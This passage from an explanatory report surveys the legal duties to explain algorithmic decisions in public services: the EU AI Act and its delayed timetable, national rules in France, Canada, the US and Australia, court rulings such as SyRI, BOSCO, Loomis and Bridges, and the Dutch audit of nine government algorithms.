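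Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The deploying agency must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Although such oversight may not work in practice, these rules could protect the official who signs the letters, because an agency that gave her four minutes for each case would struggle to show that she had a real opportunity to override the model.

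The Act also determines who counts as the provider, and so who must write the explanation. An agency that turns a general tool into a high-risk system, for example by using it to assess benefit claims, becomes the provider. The original company must then supply documentation, known limits and failure modes, and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An agency that ignored such a notice would have to explain a system whose maker had no duty to help. This seems a fair way to assign responsibility, but it might leave a regulator with a poor explanation.

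Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most of the systems on the Annex III list. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, whom it will affect, the risks to those people, the human oversight and what will happen if the risks materialise. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment need not explain the model, but it covers how the agency uses the system, which the provider's technical file can easily miss. The different degrees of pressure that the Allegheny tool puts on staff, for instance, would belong in the assessment. Since the 2026 amendment, agencies may reuse or refer to parts of their data protection impact assessment.

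### The delayed timetable and the missing standards

Very little of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to begin.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits |
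| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

According to the Official Journal, which is authoritative, the European Parliament adopted its position on the EU regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the text on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its author updated in October 2026, instead gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026.

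The 2030 deadline matters more to public services than the others. If a type of high-risk system is already in lawful use when the high-risk duties begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare model that an office installed in 2025 and left unchanged could therefore run for five years without a technical file.

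Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the amendment did leave most of those demands in place. But the delay is a substantial loss for someone whose claim is decided in 2028.

Legislators justified the delay partly by the lack of harmonised standards, technical specifications that tell companies how to meet the Act's requirements. A company that follows them is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The others, including those on logging, transparency and human oversight, are still in development. Until they are published, providers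 have to judge for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" means.

Member states have also been late in designating national regulators. The deadline was August 2025, but when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in the summer of 2026, only a few had notified the Commission of a single point of contact. In Bovens's terms, several countries had upcoming duties to give an account but no designated forum to receive it.

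### Whether Article 86 waits for 2027

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's original proposal contained no individual rights of this kind. Legislators added this one during negotiations. The current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions an agency bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the agency of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

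The right under Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in covering decisions that a person makes with a model's help, so the applicant whose payment an official stopped could use it. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it excludes systems that are high-risk solely because they are part of a regulated product. A patient whose scan a medical device misreads would therefore normally have no claim under it.

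It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 is already in force. The amending regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the same date before the amendment. The reasons for the delay do not count against this reading, because an agency does not need a technical standard to tell someone what part a model played in her case.

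An agency's first answer would be that the right in Article 86 concerns "high-risk" systems, and that the rule classifying them as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to the systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists.

The agency's stronger argument is that the rule on older systems excludes their operators from "this Regulation" as a whole, except for its prohibitions, and the Act counts deploying agencies as operators. Nearly every listed system now in public use predates December 2027, so on this reading Article 86 will not apply to it until its design changes significantly or the 2030 deadline arrives. The amending regulation does not address the conflict. Article 86 is not formally postponed until the 2027 date, but a claimant who relied on it today would take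 a considerable risk.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not include this test, but it would be a useful test of quality, since a statement that "a risk model supported the assessment" would fail it.

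### Rules written for public agencies

France has the most specific rule on what an agency must tell an individual. Under its code on relations between the public and the administration, an agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must tell her in intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
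- which data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to her situation
- the operations that the algorithm carried out

The rule applies even to algorithms that only advise. The office in the earlier example, which uses a points table, could comply by sending the applicant the calculation of her own score. It would have difficulty complying with a complex black-box model, because such a model has no single weight for each input. The French list therefore favours interpretable models without naming them. Agencies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms used in their individual decisions, which gives outsiders some way to check compliance. But the code protects several kinds of secret, including information whose disclosure would hamper the detection of offences, and an agency could invoke that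 exception for a fraud model.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires more explanation when the stakes are higher. A federal department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places a system on one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. At level I, the department need only explain common results, for instance on a web page. At level II, it must explain a refusal if the person asks. At levels III and IV, it must include an explanation with every refusal, and a human must make the final decision.

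Amendments in 2023 specified what the explanation covers, including the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria, the output and the principal factors behind the decision. The directive also requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary software for audits, investigations and legal proceedings, so a supplier's trade secrets should not prevent an inquiry by regulators or courts. But the directive is an internal government policy, so a claimant probably cannot enforce it as she could a statute.

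In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to document that they followed its minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight, offer a route of appeal and consult users and the public. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

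None of these practices requires an agency to explain how the model reaches its results. If an agency cannot see a supplier's code or data, the memorandum lets it test the system by submitting queries and observing the answers. This outcome testing is close to what Coglianese and Lehr think American law requires. It would catch low precision in the welfare model but could easily miss the foreign-passport input. The memorandum is stricter about responsibility, because somebody has to sign the impact assessment and accept the risk. A person refused a benefit can appeal but has no express right to an explanation. OMB also dropped the requirement in the previous memorandum, M-24-10, to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The memorandum does not cover county agencies such as Allegheny's.

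In Australia, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 allows a person affected by many kinds of federal decision to request a written statement of the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons. The Act does not require agencies to describe a model, but an agency would find it hard to justify stopping a payment by giving only a model's score. From 10 December 2026, amendments made to the Privacy Act in 2024 require privacy policies to state which kinds of significant decision a computer program makes or substantially assists, and what kinds of personal information it uses. People can learn from this that a model is used, but little about how it works.

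### Liability for damage

A person claiming compensation also needs evidence about the model. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

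Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require the manufacturer to present it understandably. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The directive therefore shifts the risk of an unexplained system to the manufacturer, which is best placed to explain it, but does not specify what form the explanation should take.

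The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It would help a patient whose cancer a defective scanning tool missed, but not normally someone whose benefit an office wrongly refused. An unpaid benefit is a purely economic loss, and the directive's recitals say that neither purely economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. A claimant who became ill as a result of the refusal might have a case, but it would be against the manufacturer, and an agency that built a model for its own use may not count as one. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, which might have helped in more of these cases, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

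### The rules compared

| Rule | Who explains to whom | Required content | Main purpose | Stated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Agency to affected person | Logic, significance and consequences | Accountability | "Meaningful" |
| UK GDPR, Art. 22C | Agency to affected person | Information about the decision | Accountability | None |
| AI Act, Art. 11 and Annex IV | Provider to regulator | Logic, design choices, data, tests, limits | Compliance | "Clear and comprehensive" |
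| AI Act, Art. 12 | System log, for provider, agency and regulator | Events during use | Both | Enough to trace how the system functioned |
| AI Act, Arts. 13 and 14 | Provider to agency and its staff | Accuracy, limits, how to interpret and override | Both | "Sufficiently transparent" |
| AI Act, Art. 27 | Agency to regulator | Use, people affected, risks, oversight | Compliance | None |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | Agency to affected person | System's role, main elements of the decision | Accountability | "Clear and meaningful" |
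| French administrative code | Agency to affected person; partly to the public | Contribution, data, weights, operations | Both | Intelligible |
| Canadian directive | Department to affected person | Role, data, criteria, output, main factors | Both | "Meaningful", in plain language |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency to its own officials and OMB | Tests, impacts, acceptance of risk | Compliance | None for explanations |
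| Australian duty to give reasons | Agency to affected person | Findings, evidence, reasons | Accountability | None specific to models |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer to claimant, through the court | Relevant evidence | Responsibility | Understandable, if the court so orders |

As the last column shows, the main gap is that legislators wrote a good deal about how clear an explanation should be and almost nothing about its faithfulness. Suppose the welfare office sends the applicant a feature attribution that explains her score by the income mismatch and assigns nothing to her foreign passport, although the passport added 0.10. The explanation would be clear to her but wrong, and neither Article 86 nor the Canadian directive sets a test that would expose the error. Annex IV requires metrics and signed test reports for a model's accuracy, but nothing equivalent for explanations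 of its output.

The AI Act provides for fines on those who give regulators incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. It has no matching provision for misleading answers to the affected person, and Article 86 is not among the duties for which the Act itself sets maximum fines. Member states can add penalties, and the forthcoming standard on transparency could specify how to check an explanation against the model. Until then, an agency that has to explain a black-box model can choose the explanation method that gives the most convenient answer.

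## What courts have decided

Legislators have mostly left judges to decide how full an explanation must be and whether it must match what the system actually did. Judges have begun to answer these questions, mainly in disputes over secret systems. Few of their rulings concern models too complex for their users to explain.

### What counts as an explanation in EU law

The most detailed ruling on what people must be told about automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her credit standing as too low. When she asked how, the company relied on trade secrecy. An Austrian court found that she had not received the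 "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. The Vienna administrative court that had to enforce this finding was unsure what information would be enough, so it referred the matter to the EU court.

CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the case, reports that the Vienna court thought the customer should get the data behind each factor, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The court also wanted her to get a list of other people's scores under the same rule, for six months before and after hers. Such a list would help to show whether the company had treated her like everyone else, which Kroll and colleagues try to establish with cryptographic proofs. The intervals suggest a scorecard, which is similar to the points table, but the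 company's secrecy makes it hard to be sure.

The Court of Justice of the European Union asked for a shorter and plainer explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, and how. The word "actually" makes this requirement close to the faithfulness test that the statutes lack, and a welfare office that left the foreign passport out of its explanation would not meet this requirement. But the court did not say how anyone should check an explanation against the model, so a claimant would still need to find out about the passport some other way.

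Giving people only a formula is not enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) explains that the court reasoned from the purpose of the right. It said people need the information to state their view and contest the decision, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step would help most of them do that. This rule suits the affected person but would be wrong for a regulator, who can do much more with the formula than with a plain-language paragraph.

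The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation can help people spot an error in their records, such as a wrong income figure. But several counterfactuals are usually true, and the agency chooses which to disclose. Suppose an earlier claim adds 0.05 to an applicant's score and a foreign passport adds 0.10. The agency could truthfully tell an applicant who scored 0.22 that she would have avoided the flag with one fewer claim, without telling her that a domestic passport would have had the same effect.

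The court held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The customer may therefore never see the method, but the body judging her complaint can. In Bovens's account of accountability, that body is the forum, which most needs to see the method.

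The case concerned a private company, but the same GDPR right binds public agencies. It also bears on agencies that buy scores. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025) points to the court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. If judges apply the same reasoning to benefits, a welfare office whose officials nearly always followed a purchased score could not avoid the duty to explain by showing that an official had signed the decision. However, the GDPR lets national legislators restrict the right for purposes that include social security, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A government could try to use that exception for a fraud model. British courts may take account of the ruling but do not have to follow it.

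### Systems that change their own rules

Two European courts have ruled on systems that an agency is unable to explain, although neither case involved such a system.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022, a Belgian human rights group challenged the rules under which EU countries screen air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Software compares each passenger's booking data with "pre-determined" criteria, and an official reviews any match. The Court of Justice held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. It reasoned partly that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewing official cannot check the match properly and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court. The official's review mattered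 in practice, since at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

The court also said that when a passenger sues, the judge must have access to the grounds, the evidence, the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must have the same access unless state security is at stake. This is a right to a global explanation as well as a local one, and it goes further than the rule in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

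The scope of the exclusion is less clear. The court described the forbidden systems as "machine learning", but most models in public use, like the welfare model, do not change between versions. If the makers retrained such a model, tested it and had a manager approve the new version, the criteria would be fixed before anyone applied them. But the court's concern about opacity applies equally to a fixed neural network whose results nobody can explain.

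France's Conseil constitutionnel had set a similar limit in 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, when it reviewed a bill that allowed agencies to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The challengers argued that self-learning algorithms could revise their own rules, leaving an agency unaware of the rules behind its decisions. The Conseil upheld the bill but read strict conditions into it. The agency must keep control of the algorithm and its changes so that it can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. An agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

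The legislature created the duty to explain in detail. According to a note to an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, the aim was to stop agencies from making automatic decisions with algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, such as deep learning. The Conseil's wording is narrower because it singles out algorithms that revise themselves, but an agency that used a fixed deep-learning model would still have to meet the duty to explain.

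The Conseil also limited the French code's exception for secrets. If an agency cannot disclose how an algorithm works without harming a protected interest, such as the detection of offences, it may not base any individual decision on that algorithm alone. On an administrative appeal, the agency must re-examine the case without relying exclusively on the algorithm, and a judge can demand to know the algorithm's characteristics. The rule no longer applies once an official takes a real part in the decision, and the GDPR has the same gap.

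### Secret rules in the Netherlands and Spain

The Dutch system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked records from several public bodies to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including debts and health insurance. A foundation replaced names with codes, compared the records with a risk model and passed the hits to a government inspectorate. Analysts there decided which people to report as worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing. Several civil society groups and a trade union federation sued the State.

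The State kept almost everything about the SyRI model secret, because people who knew the indicators might change their behaviour. It told the court that the model gave points for each indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged cases above a cut-off. It called this a simple decision tree and denied that SyRI used deep learning or was self-learning. If that description is accurate, SyRI was a set of fixed rules and not machine learning in the usual sense. The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) records that the judges could not check the description, because they had neither the model nor any objectively verifiable information about it. For the purposes of the case, they assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but they noted that the law allowed it.

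The court also considered discrimination. The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased connections, for example with low income or an immigrant background. Again, they could not assess whether the safeguards neutralised that risk without seeing the indicators, the model and the method of analysis. A human check for false positives did not reassure them, because the way the analysts made their final selection was also secret.

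The court held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was too opaque and too hard to verify for anyone to conclude that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate. The failure to explain the system therefore counted against the State, although the claimants could not prove bias and the court did not find that SyRI discriminated. The judges also objected to the quantity of data and to the lack of an independent check before each project. They accepted that risk profiling was not unlawful in itself, and they left open whether other safeguards could make up for a lack of insight into the model. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

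A Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill, using fixed rules that programmers wrote from a decree. In September 2018, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the first two but not the code, which it thought intellectual property law protected. In *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), Civio described the question for the Supreme Court as whether government can use intellectual property as an excuse to hide how programs decide on people's rights.

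Two lower courts had sided with the ministry, and the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) sets out their reasons. The ministry had released two documents, one describing the program's functions and the other its response to typical cases. The first court thought these showed how the program worked and whether it worked properly. It also reasoned that an applicant could challenge a decision in court, where a judge would check it against the decree, not the software. Both courts accepted evidence from the ministry's technical staff that attackers could search the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach connected databases, which hold tax records and data on disability and gender-based violence.

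The first court overlooked that a program may not do what its specification describes, and that tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Civio alleged that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. Somebody with the code could look for other such errors before they harmed anyone, whereas an appeal corrects one decision at a time and depends on the applicant suspecting a mistake. As a fallback, Civio asked for only the lines of code that produce the decision, so that it could compare them with the legal conditions.

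On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court weighed the competing interests and decided that Civio should have the source code. According to the court's published headnote, access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. An analysis on the legal website Derecho Artificial interprets the ruling as treating BOSCO as a system that makes decisions, not just an aid to officials.

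The result would be less useful for machine learning. A reader can check BOSCO's code against the decree line by line because the code contains the rule itself. The source code of a machine-learning system does not contain the rule, and even if a court ordered an agency to publish a complex model's weights, nobody could check them against a statute this way.

### Two American answers to a secret score

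American judges have mostly treated the subject as a question of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before government takes away a person's liberty or property. In each of two well-known cases, a private company refused to disclose how it calculated a score, but the courts reached different results.

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the Texas average and divided the difference by its margin of error. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest band. EVAAS was fitted to data, as machine-learning models are, but it came from an older statistical tradition. Between 2012 and 2014, pupils' performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

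In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that no teacher could confirm her own score without the data behind all the others. SAS would not show the teachers or even the district the software that produced the scores, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce them. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a known mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might alter everyone else's score.

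The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use after a laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. The appeal court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston teachers were in a worse position, since a second laboratory can repeat a drug test but nobody outside SAS could replicate the teachers' scores. The judge let their claim about unfair procedure go forward but did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if an agency makes employment decisions with secret algorithms that deny minimum due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

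The teachers lost on another claim, that EVAAS was too biased, unstable and secretive to be a rational way of finding good teachers. To win, they had to show that the scores had no reasonable connection to that goal, and one of their own experts conceded that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The judge dismissed the claim because the constitution allows government to use "blunt tools". Because the model was secret, each teacher had a good argument that she could not check her own score, but the constitution offered no effective way to test whether the model met a decent standard overall.

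The case settled before trial, three years after the union sued on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

The other case had the opposite outcome. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with a larger group. Loomis scored high on all three scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept secret how the tool weighted its inputs.

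In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. The court said that Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed its factors, but that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his history, which he could check and correct. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

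The Wisconsin Supreme Court set conditions on the future use of COMPAS scores at sentencing. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). Each report must also include warnings that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders too high, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

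It is hard to see how a judge can use these warnings, because knowing that scores may be too high for some groups does not help her work out how much to discount a particular defendant's score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that the Supreme Court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, since counsel for both sides had few answers to its questions about how the tool works. The court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. The parties also disagreed about how COMPAS took gender into account, but the court accepted the use of gender as a way of making the predictions more accurate.

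The two cases differ mainly in the role of the score. The Houston judge did not believe that anyone would ignore the score by which the district defined an ineffective teacher. The Wisconsin judges accepted that the score had only confirmed what the rest of the file showed. But they had to rely on the sentencing judge's own account for this, and he had told Loomis at the hearing that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. The claimants also differed in what they could check. Loomis could catch a wrong record, the first of the five faults that might explain a wrong benefit decision, but not a coding error or biased training data. A Houston teacher could see little more than a list of her pupils and her share of their teaching.

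### The duty to inquire in English law

English judges can also examine whether an official who relied on a model's advice asked the right question and took reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This duty comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* in 1976. There, a minister had ordered a council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for them in time. He knew that teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

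Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty covers AI advice. The safeguards for solely automated decisions no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, but the official still needs a sufficient basis for relying on the system's output. Huq therefore says that an authority that relies heavily on a recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and that the inquiry should go further the more the authority relies on the system. This commentator's argument was published in December 2026 and is not yet a rule that applicants can count on.

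Even if the courts accept it, the duty is fairly weak. The authority decides what to look into and how far to go. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough, and the missing information must be so central that its absence makes the decision irrational. A judge may not intervene just because she would have made more inquiries. Huq cites *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014) for these limits, and *Balajigari* (2019) for the point that good information matters more when an official has wide discretion. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether such a lenient standard is adequate for AI. Huq thinks it is, because facts about a system's reliability become central once an authority depends on that system.

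The duty would probably lead the welfare office to test outcomes rather than seek an explanation. An official who treated every flag as proof of fraud, unaware that 70% of flags are false alarms, would be open to challenge. A manager who had read a validation report with the precision, recall and error rates could say she knew enough. She would have complied without learning that the model adds 0.10 for a foreign passport, unless she had reason to suspect it.

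A statutory duty can be more demanding. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, a clear use of machine learning. British equality law requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, and the police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court held that the police had breached this duty and could not pass it on to the supplier. It made no finding that the software was biased. A claimant who suspects a proxy in a benefits model is therefore more likely to succeed by showing that the agency never looked for one than by proving that it exists.

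### How much the missing explanation mattered

| Case | System | Why there was no explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dun & Bradstreet* | Credit score, method not public | Trade secret | Failure to explain is unlawful in itself |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | Self-learning systems in general | Complexity | Such systems excluded from passenger screening |
| Decision 2018-765 DC | Any algorithm that decides alone | Complexity or secrecy | Agency may not use it as the sole basis |
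| SyRI | Fixed rules, according to the State | Secret, to prevent evasion | Court could not verify safeguards; legislation fell |
| BOSCO | Fixed rules | Intellectual property and security | Source code to be disclosed |
| *Houston* | Statistical model | Trade secret | Due process claim could go to trial |
| *Loomis* | Statistical risk score | Trade secret | Court managed without, and required warnings |
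| *Bridges* | Machine learning | Trade secret | Police failed in their duty to check for bias |

A lack of explanation was most clearly unlawful in itself where a court read a right to an explanation into the rules, as in *Dun & Bradstreet* and the French decision. In the SyRI case and *Bridges*, the lack of explanation prevented anyone from proving or ruling out bias, and the judges held this against the public body because it had a duty to justify or check its system. The Houston teachers had the burden of proving that EVAAS was irrational, and they could not do so. The burden of proof may therefore affect the result more than how much anyone can explain about the system.

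Judges did not need an explanation when they had another basis for the decision. The Wisconsin court could rely on the defendant's criminal record and the sentencing judge's reasons. The lower Spanish courts thought any judge could check a refusal against the decree. Such a check works when the law says who qualifies, but not when a model selects people to investigate, because no statute says who should be flagged and so there is no right answer to compare with the model's.

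In these cases, secrecy was far more often the obstacle to explaining the system than complexity was. Courts can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, inspecting the material in private or ruling against the side that withholds it. These remedies do not help if the agency discloses everything and still cannot say why the model flagged someone. None of these courts had to decide whether a feature attribution for a particular person was faithful to the model.

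The cases are also a poor sample of what goes wrong. Most disputes never reach judgment, and Houston's ended in a settlement before a final ruling on the teachers' claim. Those that do reach judgment tend to have determined claimants backed by an organisation. Civio, for example, needed almost seven years to obtain a ruling on a program that decides on a discount. People whom a model wrongly flags may not know that a model was involved. The SyRI legislation did not require anyone to tell them, and The Hague court struck it down at the request of organisations, declaring the claims of the two individuals inadmissible.

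## What audits and inquiries into real systems found

Auditors and inquiries can choose a system to examine without waiting for a claimant, as judges must. They can also ask for its code and records and question the people who run it. In the cases below, they relied mainly on error rates, code and paperwork. They used explanations of the model more often to decide where to look than to reach their conclusions.

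### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2021 the Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one in consultation with many agencies (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT management. Four ethical principles, including explainability, apply across all these areas.

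The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) then tested nine algorithms in use. Its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), warns against generalising from the results because the auditors chose systems with a large impact and a high risk of misuse. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element.

| Task | Type | Result | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed | |
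| Addresses for traffic fines | Data matching | Passed | |
| Checks on social assistance | Data matching | Passed | |
| Covid support for firms | Risk classification | Failed | IT management |
| Housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed | IT management |
| State pension | Decision tree | Failed | IT management |
| Earlier registrations of migrants | Search function | Failed | Outsourcing, IT management |
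| Quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed | Outsourcing, no privacy assessment, inputs unknown |
| Forecasts of crime | Learning model | Failed | No bias check, no privacy assessment |

Poor IT management is relevant to explanation because it can obscure who is responsible for how an algorithm works. The six agencies that failed could not show that only authorised staff could access the algorithm and its data or change the algorithm. If an agency doesn't know who can change its housing benefit rules, it will struggle to identify who made a particular change.

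The auditors inspected the models and could explain in outline how they worked. They write that algorithms are often not a black box to an auditor. But seven of the nine models were technically simple, and an outline of how a model works would not be enough to find a proxy like the foreign passport in the welfare example.

The exception was the software that checks passport photos. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the software's development and maintenance under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The agency did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked properly. It would not have known if the software rejected photos of people of one nationality more often. The auditors attributed these problems to the contract, though image recognition is also hard to interpret.

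From the lists of inputs, the auditors established that six of the algorithms did not use nationality or anything derived from it. They also accepted that the housing benefit algorithm had to consider nationality or residence status, because the law makes it a condition of the benefit. Leaving out such variables does not rule out bias, though. The police model used none of them, but it learned from past crime records, which may reflect heavier policing of some neighbourhoods. Only comparing results between groups could show any bias, and most of the agencies had never done this.

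The audit had limited consequences. The junior minister responsible for digitisation asked IT and privacy officers whether the agencies could keep using the six failed algorithms while repairing them, and accepted the officers' assurance that they could. Several agencies disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes the responses of the police and the migration directorate as particularly worrying.

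In its next review, in October 2024, the office counted the AI systems that central government was using or had tested. It found 433, and government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that agencies had entered only 5% in the public register of algorithms. A regulator can't ask for an explanation of a system it doesn't know about. Agencies rated 30 systems as high-risk, but the Court noted that they have an incentive to avoid that label because it brings the stricter duties of the AI Act.

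### A published formula and the software that ignored it

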